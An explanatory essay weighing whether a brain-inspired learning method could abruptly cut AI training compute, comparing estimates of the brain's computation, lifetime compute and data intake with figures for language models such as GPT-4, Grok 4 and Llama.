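# Could a brain-like breakthrough suddenly make AI far more compute-efficient?

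## What compute efficiency means and how the argument from the brain runs

Compute efficiency measures how few arithmetic operations an AI method needs to reach a given level of performance. The largest AI systems need an enormous number, whereas the human brain appears to reach general intelligence with modest computation and little data. Some forecasters infer from this that a much more efficient way of learning exists and that AI researchers could find it. If they did, the computation needed to build a given system might quickly fall by a factor of a hundred or a thousand. The strength of this inference from the brain depends a good deal on how efficiency is defined and which tasks it is measured on.

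### Training, running and scaling laws

Today's leading AI models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has an adjustable strength, called a weight, and training sets these weights. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the network processes examples, and when its output is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve it. For a language model, each example is a stretch of text, and the task is to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Developers repeat this over billions or trillions of examples. Most of the leading models use the transformer, a design from 2017. Its central component, attention, picks out the parts of the input that matter most for the prediction. Before 2017, the leading design for language was the LSTM, a recurrent network that takes in text one token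 at a time.

Engineers count the arithmetic in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. Training compute is the total over the whole training run. A common approximation is six operations per weight per token, so training a model with one billion weights on 20 billion tokens of text takes 6 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10¹⁰, or 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Running compute is the number of operations per second (FLOP/s) needed to use the trained model, and it is far smaller. Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, but a cluster of only a few to run.

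A brain's operations per second correspond to running compute. Its lifetime compute, the total number of operations from birth to adulthood, is a closer match for training compute, and is the relevant figure for how little compute a mind needs to learn.

Training compute buys performance at a fairly regular rate, and a scaling law is a fitted curve that describes the rate. Performance here usually means loss, a number for how badly a model predicts text it has not met before. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, fit curves of the form

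loss = E + A / C^α

where C is training compute, A is a constant and E is a floor that no model can get under, because text is partly unpredictable. For their transformers α came out at 0.093. Ten times the compute therefore removes about 19 per cent of the loss above the floor, and the next tenfold increase removes 19 per cent of what remains. This is why progress by brute scale is so expensive, and why a better method is worth so much. The curves have a limit, though: *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) points out that they predict loss reliably and performance on individual tasks poorly. A tenfold saving at equal loss may be more or less than tenfold for some ability that people care about.

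### Compute, data and energy

People often conflate three kinds of efficiency when they discuss the brain, though the three can vary independently. Compute efficiency is how few operations a method needs, and data efficiency is how few examples it needs. Energy efficiency is how little energy a physical system uses for a given computation.

A method can save data by spending compute. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) studied how to train a language model with only 200 million tokens of text but unlimited compute. Repeating the text more often or enlarging the model helped at first, but eventually made the loss worse because the models began to fit quirks of the training text. Much stronger regularisation (a penalty on large weights) prevented this. They did better still by training several models on the same tokens, each with different random starting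 weights and a different order of text, and averaging their predictions. Five models of 1.4 billion weights each did as well as the standard recipe would have with 3.75 times as much text. However, this takes more compute, both to train five large models and to run all five for every prediction.

Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *q0*, report a starker trade of compute for data efficiency. Their baseline trains eight models of 1.8 billion weights each, and each model makes 32 passes over the same 100 million tokens. Together the models process 25.6 billion tokens to get as much from those 100 million as the reference recipe gets from about a billion. Distillation can recover some of the extra compute needed to run an ensemble. Kim and colleagues trained one small model on the output of an ensemble of eight and kept 83 per cent of the ensemble's benefit. This doesn't save training compute,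 because the ensemble has to be trained first.

A child learns to talk from far fewer words than a language model does. This is a difference in data efficiency, and we can't infer from it how much computation the child's brain does per word, which could be very little or a great deal.

Energy use can also change while compute stays the same. Gundlach and colleagues mention Flash Attention, which carries out the transformer's attention calculation in less time and with less energy but with the same number of operations. The brain's low power consumption could likewise come from its hardware, in which case a new learning algorithm on ordinary chips would not reproduce it.

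### Measuring a gain, and a jump

To compare two training methods, researchers use the compute-equivalent gain. Gundlach and colleagues define it as a function f. Take an old method with compute C. The new method has gain f(C) if it reaches the same performance with compute C / f(C):

performance of new method at C / f(C) = performance of old method at C

Suppose f = 10 and the old method uses 10²⁵ FLOP. The new method then needs 10²⁴ FLOP for an equally good model. A developer who keeps the original budget gets a model that the old method would need 10²⁶ FLOP to produce, provided that f is still 10 at that scale. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, calls this larger figure effective compute.

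The gain f grows with C if the new method has a steeper scaling law. Gundlach and colleagues compared transformers with LSTMs and measured a gain of 7.9 at an easy target loss and 29 at a harder one. Their fitted exponents imply that f roughly doubles with every tenfold increase in compute.

The formula gives no value for f if one of the methods levels off, so that no amount of compute gets it to the target. This matters for anyone who believes that transformers will never reach general intelligence, however much compute they use. On that view, the claim that a brain-like method could reach it is about a new capability, and it makes no sense to ask how many times less compute that method would need. As a claim about efficiency, the argument from the brain assumes that existing methods would eventually get there with enough compute.

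AI methods improve all the time, so a large gain is not necessarily a jump. In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (artificial general intelligence), the research group AI Impacts defines a discontinuity as an advance that pushes some measure of progress well above its earlier trend. The size of a discontinuity is the number of years of progress at the past rate that would have produced the same improvement. The group's example is computer chess, where ratings rose in 2007 by a little over five years' worth of progress at once.

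A sudden gain in compute efficiency can be converted into years of ordinary progress. If efficiency normally improves by a factor of r each year, a sudden gain of g equals log g / log r years. With r = 3 and g = 1,000, that is 6.9 / 1.1, or about 6.3 years. The result is sensitive to r. One contributor to Epoch AI's newsletter guesses, with great uncertainty and speaking only for himself, that the ordinary rate is nearer tenfold a year, which would make the same thousandfold gain equal to only three years. AI Impacts considers discontinuities of more than ten years of progress rare. If efficiency normally improves 3x a year, a breakthrough would have to improve it about 59,000-fold to equal ten years of progress.

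For comparison, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that the transformer was about 7 times as compute-efficient as earlier designs, with a wide interval from 3.3 to 45.7, and equates this gain to nearly two years of progress. On this estimate, the best-known invention in the field was a modest jump in efficiency, despite its later importance.

A sudden discovery does not always have a sudden effect. The transformer was a sudden discovery in that a single paper introduced it. But according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), LSTMs are more efficient at small scales, and the transformer's advantage emerges in larger models. Much of the benefit therefore came only when developers trained such models. A plot of the best available performance by year could look fairly smooth despite the change in method. The forecasters in question have in mind a sudden effect, which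 would appear as a break in that line. This requires f to be large at budgets developers already have, and developers must be able to use the method before ordinary progress would have delivered the same gain.

### The four premises

With these terms the argument can take a definite form.

1. The brain reaches general intelligence on modest computation.
2. Its efficiency comes from how it learns, more than from what evolution built in.
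3. Researchers can find that method and run it on ordinary chips.
4. The gain would come in one large step.

Therefore a brain-like discovery could suddenly make AI far more compute-efficient.

The first premise fixes how much there is to gain. Suppose, purely for illustration, that lifetime compute is 10²⁴ FLOP and that a transformer of equal ability would take 10²⁷. The brain would then be proof that a gain of 1,000 is possible for something. If the two figures turned out about equal, there would be no gap to explain and the argument would stop here. (A method better than the brain's might exist all the same, but the brain would be no evidence for it.)

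The second premise depends on what counts as learning. Developers often adapt a finished model to a new purpose with a short additional round of training, known as fine-tuning, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) puts the compute this usually takes at under 1 per cent of that used in the original training. Someone who saw only the fine-tuning would think the model was an extremely efficient learner. Childhood may be similar. If a newborn's brain already contains much of the solution, then evolution did the compute-intensive part over many generations, and lifetime compute leaves out most of the total. If evolution supplied little beyond a good learning rule, then lifetime compute is roughly the right number, and the gap in efficiency between the brain and AI is real.

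The third premise holds only if researchers can discover the brain's method and that method also runs efficiently on existing chips. A method that suits living tissue might require operations that current processors perform badly. The discovery would then be of great scientific interest, but its practical effect would have to wait for new hardware.

Even if all of this is true, the gain might arrive in pieces. Ten 2x improvements multiply to a 1,024x gain, but if researchers found one a year, the result would look like ordinary, rather slow progress. The fourth premise therefore needs its own support, and the closest thing to that support is what AI Impacts calls the "one algorithm" argument. If a technology is conceptually simple, people should discover it in a few steps or even one, and if it is also valuable, each step should bring a large improvement. One reason to think intelligence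 is simple in this sense is that it evolved relatively quickly.

AI Impacts finds the argument weak. People have invented many simple things, and large discontinuities have been rare anyway, so simplicity alone cannot make one likely. Their discussion also raises a bigger problem for the argument from the brain, which is that present-day deep learning, the training of many-layered networks described above, may already be the simple algorithm, with only hardware and adjustment still to come. If so, intelligence could rest on a single powerful idea without any breakthrough ahead. The evidence against this possibility is the brain's apparent efficiency, so the argument depends again on the first two premises.

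### What depends on the answer

Forecasts and rules that rely on compute mostly assume that there will be no sudden jump in efficiency. Gundlach and colleagues note that many forecasts of AI capabilities assume smooth exponential gains in training efficiency. For example, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) extended recent trends to the end of 2026 and projected models trained with 40 to 100 times the compute of the largest 2023 models, used 3 to 20 times more efficiently. A sudden gain of 1,000 times lies far outside that range. The European Union's AI Act makes a similar assumption by relying on a threshold of training compute. It does so chiefly because, as *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) explains, such a threshold makes it easy to identify potentially dangerous systems in advance. Gradual efficiency gains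 already make such thresholds less effective, and regulators can respond by lowering them. Barnett regards a dramatically more efficient paradigm as a more speculative danger, but one that could make compute thresholds obsolete. After a thousandfold gain, a model that used to take 10²⁶ FLOP to train would take 10²³, and a threshold of 10²⁵ would no longer cover it.

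## How much computation the human brain uses

Testing the first premise, that the brain uses only modest computation, requires a figure for how much it uses. Nobody can measure this directly, because brains pass electrical and chemical signals between cells rather than performing FLOP. Researchers can only estimate how much arithmetic a computer would need to do the same work. The usual starting point is a 2020 report that Joe Carlsmith wrote for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, after consulting more than 30 experts.

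Carlsmith asked how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform any mental task that a human brain can. That number may be higher than the minimum needed. He compares the problem to planning a brick bridge when the only bridge you know is a steel one. You might work out that 100,000 bricks could do the steel's job, but a better design might need far fewer. His answer also assumes that somebody already has the right program for running a human-level mind.

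### Counting signals

Carlsmith puts most weight on what he calls the mechanistic method. Neurons, the brain's main signalling cells, send out electrical impulses called spikes. A spike travels along a branching fibre to the synapses, which are the junctions with other neurons, and there it makes the receiving neuron more or less likely to fire. What happens inside a neuron can affect a task only by changing the signals the neuron sends, so a model that gets the signals right can leave out most of the biology. The core of the estimate is then a multiplication:

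FLOP/s = synapses × spikes per second × FLOP per spike through a synapse

The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses. Carlsmith thinks the average neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times a second, less often than many earlier estimates assumed. He allows 1 to 100 FLOP for each spike that reaches a synapse. One operation is enough for a simple model in which the spike adds a fixed amount to a running total in the receiving neuron, and the rest of the range allows for complications. Multiplying the low figures gives 10¹³ FLOP/s (10¹⁴ × 0.1 × 1), and multiplying the high figures gives 10¹⁷ FLOP/s (10¹⁵ × 1 × 100).

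A computer would also have to work out when each neuron fires. Carlsmith allows 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron for this, and with about 10¹¹ neurons the total again falls between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The computation needed for learning, which changes the strength of synapses, is harder to estimate, but he thinks it plausibly fits in the same range. The brain also signals in other ways, but they are mostly slower, less precise or less common than spikes, and he doubts that they add much to the total.

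The true figure could lie outside even this wide range. Beniaguev and colleagues built a very elaborate neural-network model of a single neuron, which could imply about 10²¹ FLOP/s for the whole brain. But neurons are noisy and partly redundant, so modelling every synapse may be unnecessary. Carlsmith finds the reasons for a lower figure stronger than those for a higher one.

### Other routes to the number

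Carlsmith's functional method starts from a part of the brain whose job computers can already do. EfficientNet-B2, a program that sorts photographs into categories, needs about 10⁹ FLOP per image. People recognise about ten images a second, so matching them takes 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. In his middle case, Carlsmith assumes that a program as good as a person would need 100 times as much, or 10¹² FLOP/s. He also assumes that this kind of sorting occupies 1 per cent of the visual cortex, or 0.01 to 0.1 per cent of the brain. Dividing 10¹² by those shares of the brain gives 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for the whole brain. He calls the inputs "very made-up".

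Estimates scaled up from the retina vary widely. The roboticist Hans Moravec assumed that the retina's function is to detect edges and motion and estimated that this takes 10⁹ calculations a second, which scales up to between 10¹² and 10¹⁵ for the brain. But the retina does more than that, and estimates based on neural networks that predict its output signals range from 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ for the brain. Carlsmith treats this higher range as weak evidence that his own is too low.

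Another way to estimate the brain's computation is from how much its parts communicate. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* explains that a computer has to move information between its parts as well as operate on it, and that this can limit the whole machine's performance. AI Impacts counted each spike through a synapse as one step across a network and compared the brain with supercomputers that perform 500 to 600 FLOP/s for every such step per second. This gave an estimate of 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Paul Christiano, then an adviser to Open Philanthropy, made a looser comparison with a single GPU (a graphics processor, the kind of chip that most AI runs on), which would suggest 10¹⁴ FLOP/s or less. Carlsmith did not check either estimate.

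Physics sets an approximate upper limit on how much the brain computes. Landauer's principle gives a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, and ordinary computer arithmetic erases bits. An ideal computer running on about 20 watts, as the brain does, could perform roughly 10²¹ FLOP/s at low precision. The limit is not strict, because the brain may not use operations like these. In notes of a conversation that Open Philanthropy published, the physicist Jared Kaplan compares such bounds to capping the number of fraudulent votes in an American election at the population of the world. He still finds them a useful answer to people who say we have no idea how much the brain computes.

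Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the human brain's performance on tasks, and that there is less than a 10 per cent chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed. In 2020, a V100 GPU cost about $10,000 and could perform up to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. By his central figure, ten of these chips had the raw speed of a human brain, while frontier models are trained on tens of thousands of chips.

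### The case for a lower figure

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies brain-like learning, argues in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023) that even this is too high. He regards 10¹⁴ FLOP/s as a very conservative upper bound. He gives 75 per cent odds that an RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card that performs about 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, could run an AI with the scientific ability of John von Neumann at human speed. These odds apply to a future in which people have known how to build such an AI for about three years and have had time to make it efficient. They don't cover whether anyone will discover how to build it.

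Byrnes's estimate differs from Carlsmith's partly because he uses different inputs. He prefers 10¹⁴ synapses to 10¹⁵ because he traces the larger count to an unexplained number in a talk and to a calculation that treated all neurons as if they were the well-connected cells of the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. He also prefers the lower firing rate. One FLOP per spike seems plenty to him because, on one account, cortical neurons combine their inputs using the equivalent of some logical ANDs and ORs.

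Byrnes's more interesting reason is that a computer would not have to imitate neurons at all. He compares simulating neurons to having a laptop multiply two numbers by simulating every transistor of a pocket calculator, which takes orders of magnitude longer than multiplying them directly. In 2025 he added an example from video games. The Super Nintendo console of 1990 generally ran at 3 megahertz. A programmer who wanted a perfectly faithful emulator (a program that imitates the console) struggled to get it up to full speed on a 3-gigahertz PC, a thousand times faster. Less faithful emulators had run the same games on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s, usually with a few patches, so perfect fidelity required about 120 times the clock speed.

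Byrnes would divide the brain estimate by perhaps 100 on these grounds, though he says he offers no justification for that number. The emulator analogy supports lowering the estimate better than it supports the factor of 100. The people who wrote the cruder emulators could tell which details were safe to drop because they knew what the console's chips were for, and nobody yet knows that about neurons.

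### Sparse brains and dense chips

A GPU reaches its rated speed only on dense arithmetic, which means multiplying large tables of numbers with few or no zeros. The brain is sparse, in that each neuron connects to a small share of the others and most neurons are silent at any moment. If a GPU runs a sparse network as though it were dense, most of its multiplications are by zero.

In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, Jacob Cannell, an engineer who has written at length about brains and AI hardware, accepts a figure of about 10¹⁴ synaptic operations a second for the brain, but equates it to perhaps 10¹⁶ dense FLOP/s on a GPU. A commenter on Byrnes's essay estimates that a GPU would need 10¹⁷ operations a second. If at most a tenth of the possible local connections exist, a dense table for 10¹⁴ synapses needs 10¹⁵ entries, and the GPU has to go through all of them 100 times a second.

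Memory access may be more of a bottleneck than arithmetic. A GPU must fetch a network's weights from memory before using them, whereas a synapse stores its strength where it acts on the signal. By Cannell's figures, a high-end GPU performs 10¹⁵ dense FLOP/s but only about 10¹² memory operations a second. If 10¹⁴ synaptic operations a second each need a weight from memory, the GPU is too slow by a factor of 100.

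A brain-sized network's weights also have to fit in memory. In an earlier essay, *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell estimates that a single GPU of 2021 has the arithmetic speed to run one but less than a thousandth of the memory. About 1,000 GPUs would hold the network. They could then run 1,000 copies at once, an average of about one GPU per copy, but running even one copy would require all of them. A computer engineer who commented on Byrnes's essay estimated that, at one byte per synapse, the weights would take up 68 terabytes and require 960 data-centre GPUs, costing about $24 million.

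Byrnes replies that all of this assumes one stored number per synapse, and that people know far too little to fill that much memory. He supposes that about a tenth of the cortex holds the kind of knowledge a language model has, such as vocabulary and celebrity gossip. He guesses that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, would compress to about 100 gigabytes, and he thinks it holds 100 times more of this knowledge than any person. By these figures, that tenth of a person's cortex holds about one gigabyte, and the whole cortex holds about ten gigabytes of learned knowledge, or under 100 billion bits. An RTX 4090 can read 1,000 gigabytes a second, so it could read all ten gigabytes 100 times a second.

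The memory limit is the weakest part of Byrnes's case. In 2024 he raised it to 100 gigabytes, after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word, but he kept his 75 per cent estimate. An RTX 4090 has only 24 gigabytes of memory, so a mind near the new limit would no longer fit on the card. Byrnes also reports Cannell's objection that compressed memories take more computation to consult.

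These objections concern the third premise, that the brain's method would run on ordinary chips, and don't show that the brain itself computes more. The relevant figure for that premise is the compute a GPU would need, which may be 10¹⁶ FLOP/s even if the brain's own activity amounts to 10¹⁴.

### Brains against language models in use

A transformer performs about two operations per active weight for each token it produces. (Some models use only part of the network for any one token, and the active weights are the ones in that part.) A model with 49 billion active weights that writes 100 tokens a second therefore uses

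2 × 4.9 × 10¹⁰ × 100 ≈ 10¹³ FLOP/s.

That is the bottom of Carlsmith's range, a hundredth of his central estimate and a tenth of Byrnes's upper bound. This counts against the assumption that brains use less computation than AI. Some of the brain's computation goes to seeing, hearing and balance. But even if only a tenth goes to language and abstract thought, that tenth is 10¹³ FLOP/s using Byrnes's upper bound and 10¹⁴ using Carlsmith's central estimate.

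Byrnes made a similar comparison with GPT-3. He assumed that a tenth of the cortex runs at 10¹³ FLOP/s and that a thought lasts 0.3 seconds, which gives 3 × 10¹² FLOP per thought. He took the nearest equivalent in GPT-3 to be a single forward and backward pass through the network, which uses about 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP. By this measure, GPT-3 used about a tenth as much computation per thought as the brain. A commenter put the GPT-3 figure closer to 8 × 10¹¹, which reduces its advantage to a factor of about four. It is doubtful that one pass through GPT-3 should count as a thought, and a brain can do things that no number of such passes will achieve. Still, this comparison gives no sign that the brain needs less computation to run, so any computational advantage it has must be in learning.

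### Lifetime compute

The brain's equivalent of an AI model's training compute is its FLOP/s multiplied by the time it has had to learn. Cannell uses 10⁹ seconds, or about 32 years. Growing up takes closer to 20 years, but the difference is small compared with the other uncertainties. Using Cannell's figure, lifetime compute is 10²⁴ FLOP at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and 10²³ FLOP at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4, released in 2023, and that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4, released in 2025. The table shows these figures divided by the human brain's lifetime compute, across Carlsmith's whole range of estimates.

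| Brain's running compute (FLOP/s) | Lifetime compute (FLOP) | GPT-4 training ÷ lifetime compute | Grok 4 training ÷ lifetime compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 10²² | 2,000 | 50,000 |
| 10¹⁴ | 10²³ | 200 | 5,000 |
| 10¹⁵ | 10²⁴ | 20 | 500 |
| 10¹⁶ | 10²⁵ | 2 | 50 |
| 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ | 0.2 | 5 |

On the central estimate, a person learns with a twentieth of the computation used to train GPT-4 and a five-hundredth of that used to train Grok 4. This supports the first premise, but the size of the gap is very uncertain. Estimates for a person range from more computation than GPT-4 took to one 50,000th of what Grok 4 took.

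The ratios also aren't compute-equivalent gains, because those require equal performance. Grok 4 knows far more facts than any person but is worse at some things that most people find easy. The true gap is larger than the table suggests if a transformer would need much more training than Grok 4 to match a person in every respect, and smaller if much of Grok 4's training went into knowledge that no human has. Lifetime compute also leaves out whatever evolution contributed before birth.

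Cannell thinks there may be hardly any gap between the brain and current AI. After converting sparse operations to dense ones and allowing for memory, he estimates that training a network equivalent to a human brain would take 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP on GPUs. His rough figure for GPT-4, which he calls "proto-AGI", is 10²⁵, in the middle of that range. Byrnes's figure of 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, sustained for twenty years, gives a much lower total of about 6 × 10²² FLOP, some 300 times less than GPT-4. Cannell and Byrnes roughly agree about how many operations the brain performs, but disagree about how many GPU operations are needed to match each one and how much of the brain's activity a good program could skip.

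Byrnes also points out that the ratio of training compute to running compute is far lower for brains than the ratio expected for AI. Raising a newborn to be a competent 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times the compute of one year of the engineer's work. For AI, he cites an estimate by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, that the same ratio will be several hundred million. Byrnes has no good explanation for this difference of about seven orders of magnitude. If the brain's ratio held for AI as well, anyone with hardware good enough to run a human-level system could also train one.

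Much of this difference comes from extrapolation, since Karnofsky's ratio seems to describe a future system (Byrnes thinks he projected it from current language models). For an existing model the ratio is easy to work out. With six operations per weight per token for training and two for running, the size of the model cancels:

training compute / compute for one year's running = 3 × training tokens / tokens produced in the year

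Cannell puts GPT-3's training text at about 400 billion tokens. At 100 tokens a second, the model would produce 3.2 billion in a year, and the ratio is about 380. At five a second, roughly the rate at which he thinks people take in words, the ratio is about 7,600. Both are well above 20 but far below several hundred million. To reach several hundred million at the slower rate, a human-level model would have to be trained on tens of thousands of times more text than GPT-3. The ratio therefore mostly measures data efficiency and adds little independent evidence about computation.

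One explanation of the brain's low ratio, which Byrnes associates with the researcher Carl Shulman, is that the brain is a huge network that stops training very early because people die too soon. Under the Chinchilla scaling law, a 2022 result on how to divide a compute budget between model size and training data, a model should be trained on about 20 tokens per weight. If each of the brain's 10¹⁴ synapses counts as a weight, it would need 2 × 10¹⁵ tokens, which would take about 13 million years at five tokens a second. Byrnes thinks the idea is partly right but doubts that it explains most of the difference, partly because a law fitted to transformers may not apply to the cortex.

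### What 20 watts can tell us

The most familiar evidence of the brain's efficiency is its power consumption of about 20 watts, less than a tenth of what a large GPU draws. Cannell, who uses an estimate of 10 watts, argues that consumption is so low because the brain is already near the physical limits for a machine of its kind.

Cannell's argument rests mainly on estimates of the minimum power the brain needs for its wiring and its synapses. He models a wire as a row of tiles about a nanometre long, each of which must use a minimum amount of energy to pass on a bit, and calculates that the brain's wiring needs 0.1 to 1 watt. For the synapses, he argues that an analogue device needs some 100,000 charged particles to multiply with about 8 bits of precision, because with fewer, noise would make the result too imprecise. Across the whole brain, this takes another 0.1 to 1 watt. The brain runs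 on 10 watts, which by these estimates is within a factor of ten or so of the minimum. Cannell was arguing against Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who had estimated that the brain is about half a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit allows. If Cannell is right, AI hardware that matches the brain's energy efficiency will have little room left to improve.

The pseudonymous writer DaemonicSigil replied in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*. By Landauer's principle, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit at room temperature is about 0.02 electronvolts, and the laws of physics allow a device to recover the rest of the energy that represented the bit. The minimum energy for a digital multiplication of two 8-bit numbers is then below 0.32 electronvolts, compared with about 6,000 for Cannell's analogue version. Moving a bit has no minimum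 energy, since a full hard drive drifting through space moves its bits without using any. DaemonicSigil concludes that Cannell presented limits of engineering as limits of physics. Cannell answered that he had only ever meant conventional computers, which dissipate the energy of each bit, and agreed that he should say so every time.

The dispute led to a prize contest in 2023. According to *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*, one entry that impressed the judge applied standard formulas to a real coaxial cable and found that it loses about 0.05 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, some 200 times less than Cannell's supposed minimum of 10. The judge, a self-described layman who had once given a talk supporting Cannell's view, became much more sceptical of it and thought the tile model was probably invalid. The physicist Jess Riedel had already told Open Philanthropy, in *Discussions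 with Dr. Jess Riedel Spring 2020* (2020), that the brain is very unlikely to compute near Landauer's limit. He noted that some biological systems use billions of molecules to communicate about five bits.

The argument from the brain depends little on who is right in this dispute. Cannell explicitly sets aside how good the brain's learned algorithms are in his essay, and in the discussion below it he says that a lack of algorithmic knowledge is holding AI back. Electricity is also cheap. Byrnes points out that a machine using 1,000 times the brain's power would cost about $2 an hour to run at ten cents per kilowatt-hour, so a developer with the right algorithm would hardly care.

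Comparing energy use also cannot show how many operations the brain and AI training each perform. Over 10⁹ seconds, a 20-watt brain uses 2 × 10¹⁰ joules. If a data centre performs 10¹² FLOP per joule, training GPT-4 would take 2 × 10¹³ joules, 1,000 times as much. If the brain's lifetime compute is 10²⁴ FLOP, training GPT-4 takes 20 times as many operations and 50 times as much energy per operation. The same difference could arise if lifetime compute is 10²³ FLOP, with 200 times as many operations and 5 times as much energy per operation. A better learning algorithm could reduce only the number of operations. Engineers who build neuromorphic chips, which copy features of the brain's circuits, are trying to reduce the energy per operation.

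## How little data people learn from, and what evolution supplied

The second premise is that the brain's efficiency comes more from how people learn than from what evolution built in. The main evidence for it is that children learn to talk from very little speech. The main objection is that the usual comparison between children and AI leaves out what newborns inherit from evolution, which took far longer than a childhood.

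### Words heard and words read

*Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) estimates that children hear 2 to 7 million words a year, or 24 to 84 million by the age of 12. Meta trained Llama 2, a 2023 language model, on trillions of words. One trillion words is about 12,000 to 42,000 times as many as a child hears by that age.

The ratio can be much higher. Kim and colleagues note that developers who want a model that is cheap to run now train it on about 2,000 tokens per weight. For a model with eight billion weights, training would use 16 trillion tokens, or roughly 12 trillion words, which is 140,000 to 500,000 times what the child hears. A person taking in five tokens a second, day and night, would need about 100,000 years to finish.

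The gap in computation is much smaller. Training this model takes 6 × 8 × 10⁹ × 1.6 × 10¹³, or about 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP. By Carlsmith's central estimate, a child's brain performs about 3.8 × 10²³ FLOP in twelve years. The model gets at least 140,000 times as many words as the child but uses only about twice the computation. The two don't end up with the same abilities, but the comparison shows that a learner can learn from relatively few words while doing a great deal of computation for each one.

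Counting only words may also understate how much data children get, because they see, touch and move as well as listen. If, for illustration, the eyes sent the brain one megabyte a second for 14 waking hours a day, that would come to about 2.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes over twelve years. The model's 16 trillion tokens, at four bytes each, come to 6.4 × 10¹³ bytes, so by this measure the child would have over three times as much data as the model. Most of the visual data is repetitive, though, because a room looks much the same from one second to the next. Children blind from birth also learn to talk without it, so sight probably teaches a child rather little about grammar, though a good deal about objects.

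The model also learns far more facts. Byrnes guessed that even GPT-3 had 100 times as much encyclopaedic knowledge as any person, and a typical twelve-year-old who has learned English hasn't also learned case law and organic chemistry. A fairer test would measure how much text a model needs to match a child's command of language alone.

The BabyLM Challenge, a competition that began in 2023, comes closer to this by having entrants train a language model on no more words than a child might hear. Warstadt, Choshen and colleagues (2023), in *Call for Papers*, set limits of 10 million and 100 million words and announced shared tests of grammar and language understanding. The larger limit is the 84 million words rounded up. Two of the three tracks supplied the text, and the third let entrants choose their own and add other kinds of data. The match with childhood is still loose. Only about 56 per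 cent of the supplied text is transcribed or scripted speech, partly because researchers have fewer than 10 million words of transcribed speech to children. For the second round, Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2024), in *[Call for Papers] The 2nd BabyLM Challenge*, added a track that combines text with images, so entrants can test whether sight makes up for missing words.

### Buying data efficiency with compute

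A better training recipe can narrow the gap in data. Kim and colleagues trained an ensemble of five models on 200 million tokens, and it performed as well as the standard recipe would with 3.75 times as much text. Stronger regularisation alone gave a single model of the same size (1.4 billion weights) a 2.09-fold saving. They extrapolate that an unlimited number of models of unlimited size would give a 5.17-fold saving, and they found savings of about that size at every budget they tried, up to 1.6 billion tokens. This closes little of the gap, which is 12,000-fold or more.

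It is also expensive. The paper's rule of thumb for ensembles implies that each of the five models makes 16 passes over the text. Training them then takes

5 × 6 × 1.4 × 10⁹ × 16 × 2 × 10⁸ ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

With plenty of text, a developer could use roughly the same amount of compute to train a single model of a billion weights on 20 billion tokens, 100 times as much text, and get a much better model. Developers may still want to use extra compute to make up for a shortage of text, because by Kim and colleagues' figures the stock of web text grows by 3 per cent each year while pre-training compute grows fourfold. But if children also learn from few words by doing far more computation on each, copying them would relieve the shortage of text without saving any compute.

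The paper's largest saving came from a model that had already finished its general training. Kim and colleagues took Llama 3.2 3B, a small Meta model, and trained it further on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight copies, each trained on 4 billion tokens, averaged 40.6 per cent on three mathematics tests, while one copy trained on all 73 billion tokens with the original settings averaged 39.2 per cent. Kim and colleagues call this a 17.5-fold gain in data efficiency. Some of the gain reflects poor original settings, since updating the weights after smaller batches of text raised a single model from 30.6 to 34.5 per cent. Still, a learner that already knows a lot can do well with little new data, and a child may be that kind of learner.

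### Learning an unfamiliar game

ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests how much experience a player needs in a new situation. On each turn the player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and chooses an action, such as pressing a key or clicking on a cell. The games have no instructions, so the player must work out what the controls do and what counts as winning. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark, the games draw only on basic ideas such as objects, gravity and goals, and use no words, numbers or cultural symbols.

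The foundation scores each completed level by comparing the AI's number of actions, a, with a human baseline, h:

level score = (h / a)²

An AI that takes twice as many actions as the baseline earns 25 per cent for the level, and one that takes ten times as many earns 1 per cent. Credit for beating the baseline is capped, and later levels count for more.

"Humans can solve 100%" means that some people solved each game the first time they saw it. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation required at least two of them to finish it. The human baseline is roughly the median among players who completed the level, so it excludes people who got stuck.

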